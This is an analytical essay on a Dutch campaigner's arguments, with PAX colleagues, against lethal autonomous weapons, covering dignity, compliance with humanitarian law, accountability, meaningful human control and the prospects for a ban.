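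## Her case against killer robots in her own words

Struyk made her case against killer robots mainly in 2013 and 2014, around the time of the first UN talks. She and Merel Ekelhof, a law student and PAX intern, wrote an article for the magazine *Internationale Spectator* in November 2013 and PAX's report *Deadly Decisions* a few months later. It is unclear which of them wrote what. Struyk gave her speech in Geneva on 15 May 2014 alone, so it is the best guide to her own emphasis.

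Struyk probably wrote another article, "Hoeveel autonomie geven we wapensystemen?" ("How much autonomy do we give weapon systems?"), with Daan Kayser, her colleague at PAX, because Clingendael Spectator lists it on both of their author pages. Neither page gives a date, and the title does not show whether her view had changed. A magazine's account of a 2017 debate in The Hague is better evidence of her later position.

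### The eight objections

Ekelhof and Struyk (2014), in *Deadly Decisions*, set out eight objections, which Struyk presented in Geneva in the same order:

1. Killing without a human decision is unethical in itself.
2. Leaders will go to war more easily if they risk only hardware.
3. Machines cannot tell civilians from fighters.
4. Machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain.
5. Nobody can fully answer for an unlawful attack.
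6. Governments can easily use the weapons in secret.
7. The weapons will terrify local people and provoke hatred and retaliation.
8. They may be cheap and easy to copy, so they will spread, including to armed groups.

The third and fourth objections depend on what machines can do, so better technology could in principle resolve them. The second and the fifth through eighth depend mostly on how governments, courts and populations respond. The first is meant to hold regardless of the facts. Struyk told the delegates that they should not allow these weapons "even if these machines would be able to comply with IHL" (international humanitarian law).

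Other campaigners shared much of this case. Human Rights Watch had already raised the problem of holding anyone accountable in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and it later combined legal, moral and security objections in a similar way in *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016).

### Dignity

In Geneva, Struyk said that the central issue with killer robots was human dignity, not the balance between military gain and civilian harm. She argued that humans can reflect and, in a phrase she took from Immanuel Kant, set ends for themselves, so a soldier can show more restraint than the law requires or refuse an order to kill his own country's citizens. She also asked whether it demeans everyone's life to know that a machine's calculations might write them off as collateral damage.

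Some of these reasons depend on technology. Engineers could program a machine to show restraint by holding its fire even where the law allows it to shoot. The point about refusing orders is stronger, since a government planning a massacre would control the program, but it still concerns a bad consequence of the weapons. The remaining claim is that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim however good the result. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, had raised this possibility in 2013, when he asked whether such killing might be inherently wrong even if the machines obeyed the law and saved lives on average.

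Critics object that the dignity argument applies to other weapons too. Killing someone with an artillery shell is no more respectful than leaving the killing to an algorithm, and killing out of hatred is arguably less so. Ekelhof and Struyk partly conceded this when they wrote that a commander could use a robot, like any other weapon, out of anger or revenge.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and spokesman for the campaign, gave a possible reply in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). He argued that killing in war is permissible only because a moral agent is defending himself or someone else against a threat. A machine is not a moral agent and cannot judge that a death is necessary. On this view, a shell is different because a person has at least decided what to fire it at. The argument is persuasive for a weapon that searches a wide area for people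 to kill. It is less persuasive for one that a commander sends against a particular column of tanks, and it hardly applies to missile defence, which Asaro said the campaign was not trying to ban.

Ekelhof and Struyk also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that invokes "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. They cited a survey in which most American respondents opposed killer robots, and disapproval was highest among those with a military background. In a later booklet, PAX cited an Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries were opposed. But public opinion can change, so polls cannot support an objection meant to hold regardless of circumstances.

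### Whether machines could obey the law

In the 2013 article, Struyk and Ekelhof asked whether a robot could tell a wounded soldier who wants to surrender from one who is still fighting. They thought it probably could not. Insurgents often live among civilians, so a weapon would have to understand the situation and people's intentions. Proportionality seemed to them even harder to judge, because there is no formula for how many dead children are acceptable in exchange for one terrorist. In their report, they added that courts judge such decisions by what a "reasonable person" would do.

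Their certainty varied. In the article they called it highly unlikely that killer robots could grasp the context of a conflict. In Geneva, Struyk said PAX believed that compliance with the law would "never be the case". PAX's later booklet, whose timeline ends in 2018, went back to "unlikely". The evidence supported only the cautious claim. For the technical claims the two authors relied heavily on Noel Sharkey, a fellow campaigner who also advised on the report. They also quoted the political scientist Peter Singer's remark that a computer sees an old woman in a wheelchair and a tank as "just zeros and ones". Computers do store images that way, but this does not show that they cannot tell the woman from the tank.

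Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested in 2009 that machines might match humans at this task within 20 years. Struyk and Ekelhof named him as a proponent of killer robots in an English article in February 2014, but discussed him only in a footnote in *Deadly Decisions*. Proponents argue that frightened, tired or vengeful soldiers commit crimes that a machine would not. Struyk and Ekelhof acknowledged this argument and replied that emotions also restrain cruelty, as when soldiers desert rather than kill civilians. They rejected as completely wrong the claim that robot wars would be less bloody, arguing that the risk to civilians would rise, but they gave no data.

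The United States made the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons at the UN talks in 2018. Asaro accepted that better accuracy was a plausible engineering goal but doubted that it would reduce civilian deaths overall. By his account, precision bombs cut the cost of hitting a target about tenfold, and the American armed forces then attacked ten times as many targets. He also suggested building better target recognition into weapons that people control, such as a gun that will not fire at a civilian. This would keep much of the benefit while leaving the decision to a person. It would not help when an attack comes too fast for a person to respond or when jamming cuts the link to the operator, which are two of the main military reasons for autonomy.

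### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Struyk and Ekelhof argued by elimination. Punishing the robot would be absurd and would give victims no sense of justice. That left three candidates:

- **The programmer.** Teams write millions of lines of code, and no member knows the whole program. Nobody can predict how it will behave in complex combat, especially against an enemy's unknown algorithms.
- **The maker.** Many companies supply the parts. The firm that assembles them may answer for faulty assembly, but it does not control what the robot later does, and it can warn buyers of the limits. The authors thought product liability claims had little chance.
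- **The commander.** A fully autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the commander has not ordered the particular attack. An enemy might also have hacked or jammed the weapon.

They concluded that if nobody can answer for a robot's war crimes, using it is unethical.

The argument is weakest where it concerns the commander, who chooses where and for how long to use the weapon and is already required by law to take precautions. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, a Modern War Institute critique of the campaign's standard, argues that the commander ultimately decides whether an autonomous weapon suits an operation. Releasing one whose behaviour he cannot foresee could itself be an offence. Asaro answers that a court cannot fairly convict an operator of a particular crime he could not predict, while the state can plausibly deny having intended it.

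A commander can be responsible for recklessness without being guilty of the killings that followed, and victims may find that inadequate. So there is a gap in accountability, but it is narrower than the complete "accountability vacuum" the two authors described.

How much responsibility manufacturers bear is still unsettled. Willemsen (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, found that the UN expert group's report of that year put few direct obligations on companies developing autonomous functions. He wanted continuous legal reviews of modified systems. Ekelhof and Struyk had given an example of why such reviews matter. American military lawyers separately approved the Predator drone for surveillance and the Hellfire missile, then decided that the armed Predator needed no new review.

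### Meaningful human control

The argument about responsibility leads to the campaign's main demand, "meaningful human control", because a person can answer for an attack only if he understood and controlled it. The Future of Life Institute (2017), which interviewed Struyk and the British campaigner Richard Moyes, credits Moyes with coining the phrase. Struyk helped explain and promote it.

In 2013 she and Ekelhof described an operator who has only a few seconds to veto an attack. He can stop the weapon, so there is formally a "human in the loop". But the machine has already chosen the target, and the attack goes ahead if he does nothing. He has no time to find out who is in the area or to weigh the likely harm. They concluded that control had to mean more than pressing a button when a light comes on. The operator needed enough information to form an adequate picture of the target area and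 the effects of an attack. PAX later added that the operator must also have enough time, and applied the definition to the selection and attack of "individual targets".

The example also raises a problem for their exemption of air defences such as Goalkeeper, which they justified partly because a person could still intervene. With a fast incoming missile, that intervention may be the kind of hurried veto they considered inadequate. One could defend the exemption by arguing that these systems mostly shoot at missiles in a limited space, but then the type of target and the setting matter as well as the operator's control. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first company to pledge not to build killer robots, said in FES's *Disarmament in Times of War* that people still had to work out what control means for such systems.

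Ekelhof herself became a critic of the debate. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her later doctoral research on military targeting, according to the ICRC's *Merel Ekelhof*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she questioned the assumption that a person who directly operates a crewed weapon has meaningful control. In a planned air strike, for instance, staff officers may have chosen the target and estimated the harm long before the pilot takes off. She went further in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, writing of meaningful control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice" and concluding that it was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

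This criticism is serious because it comes from someone who helped make the original case and then studied how armed forces work. It does not defeat the demand for human judgement, but it shifts attention from the last person at the controls to the whole process of choosing and approving a target. In June 2022 the Dutch cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that there was still no consensus on what the term meant.

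One reply is that the laws of war already rely on open standards such as proportionality, which armies must apply even though it has no exact measure. *Filling the Empty Box*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, proposes a principled approach to defining meaningful human control. A treaty banning weapons that lack such control would still need a clearer line than a general duty does, because governments must know which weapons they may buy.

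According to Militaire Spectator's *Autonome wapens* (2017), Struyk told the meeting in The Hague that states were struggling to define meaningful human control. PAX wanted a treaty that would define it and set out how to enforce it. She added that people must always be able to recall a system. Taken alone, that is a weaker requirement than the informed decision she had called for in 2013, but the article's account of the debate is too short to show that she had lowered her demands. She still rejected the idea that autonomous weapons were inevitable. PAX's *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023) also calls for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control.

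Leon Kester, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, disagreed with her at that meeting. He thought a model of meaningful control could be hard to design, so systems would have to understand what they were doing and be able to work with people. He was confident that humans would not lose moral control. Struyk replied that faith in technical solutions had not always turned out well.

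### War, secrecy and the spread of the weapons

The claim that robots make war easier depends on democratic politics. Ekelhof and Struyk argued that dead and traumatised soldiers make voters feel the effects of a war, and that politicians who risk only machines face less resistance. They admitted that aircraft and other inventions had also reduced the risk to soldiers, but thought that killer robots might remove it completely. The risk would disappear only if the enemy couldn't strike back, so their argument fits a powerful state's intervention abroad better than a war between two well-armed countries.

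Their evidence on secrecy and hostility came largely from drones that people control. They noted that the CIA had long refused to acknowledge its drone programme in Pakistan, and cited research on the fear that drones caused there. They also quoted a report that al-Qaeda in Yemen had grown from 200 or 300 members to more than 1,000 after American drone attacks began in 2009. The link is uncertain because Yemen was also in political turmoil in those years. Even if the attacks did cause the growth, that does not show that removing the operator would make people angrier. PAX's later booklet lists seven concerns. It does not list secrecy or local hostility separately, but it adds an arms race and the danger of unpredictable behaviour.

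The two authors discussed the spread of the weapons and cited an estimate that one could cost as little as £250. They conceded that a version this cheap would be primitive, such as a gun that fires at anyone who comes near. Their worry is still reasonable, since such a crude weapon is particularly dangerous to civilians.

### The blinding laser precedent

The comparison with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers holds in some respects. Both subjects came before the CCW, and campaigners had pressed for the earlier ban too. According to PAX, nobody has deployed blinding lasers in war, though they are technically feasible. Asaro said large arms companies are used to such rules and mainly want to know what they are.

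But the ban on blinding lasers covers only their use and transfer, while Struyk wanted to stop the development and production of killer robots too. A blinding laser is also easier to define, since its purpose is to cause permanent blindness. Autonomy depends on software that can run on a tank, an aircraft or a ship, and an update may add it later. Autonomy also offers armed forces much larger advantages than blinding lasers do. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer and professor, argued at the 2017 meeting that a ban was not an option because the technology comes from civilian industry. PAX responds by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a military use of chemistry without stopping civilian uses. The convention is a better comparison on this point than the laser ban, but states already knew how horrific chemical weapons were when they banned them, so it does not show that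 a preventive ban would work.

When the Dutch cabinet declined to support a moratorium in 2016, it told the Tweede Kamer that one was neither technically nor politically feasible.

### How the predictions have held up

Struyk and Ekelhof wrote in 2013, citing Sharkey, that a robot could barely tell a car from a person and that none could yet tell a person from a dancing bear. Sharkey was sure that in the next 20 years robots would at most learn to distinguish something like a tank from a school bus. That forecast has already proved wrong, as ordinary software can now pick out people, animals and many kinds of vehicle in live video. Some drones in Ukraine can follow a target the operator has marked and complete the attack after losing the radio link.

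The two authors were more accurate in warning that killer robots would arrive soon. In 2012 Human Rights Watch had cited experts who expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, and in 2017 Osinga still thought the technology would need that long to mature. Kargu-2 drones were used in Libya in March 2020, only seven years after their article, and The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) describes this as the first known case of killer robots hunting people. The UN report describes how the drones were programmed, but this does not prove that one of them chose and killed a person by itself.

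Dutch policy has moved beyond the unarmed, remotely controlled vehicles of 2013. Under the June 2026 defence paper, unmanned systems are to deliver more than half of operational effects within five years, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*. Unmanned systems need not be autonomous, but they make it easier to hand over more decisions to machines later.

Recognising an object is only part of what the law requires. A camera may correctly identify a man with a rifle, but he could be a fighter, a shepherd protecting his animals or a guest at a wedding where people carry weapons by custom. The last two examples come from PAX's booklet. General-purpose AI models can now describe such a scene and reason about what the man is probably doing, so Struyk's claim that a machine's "mechanical or binary intelligence" makes distinction impossible is no longer convincing.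 Tests could measure how reliably a weapon does this with poor images and an enemy trying to deceive it. Proportionality is harder to test, because experienced commanders and lawyers can disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so there may be no agreed answer to compare with the machine's.
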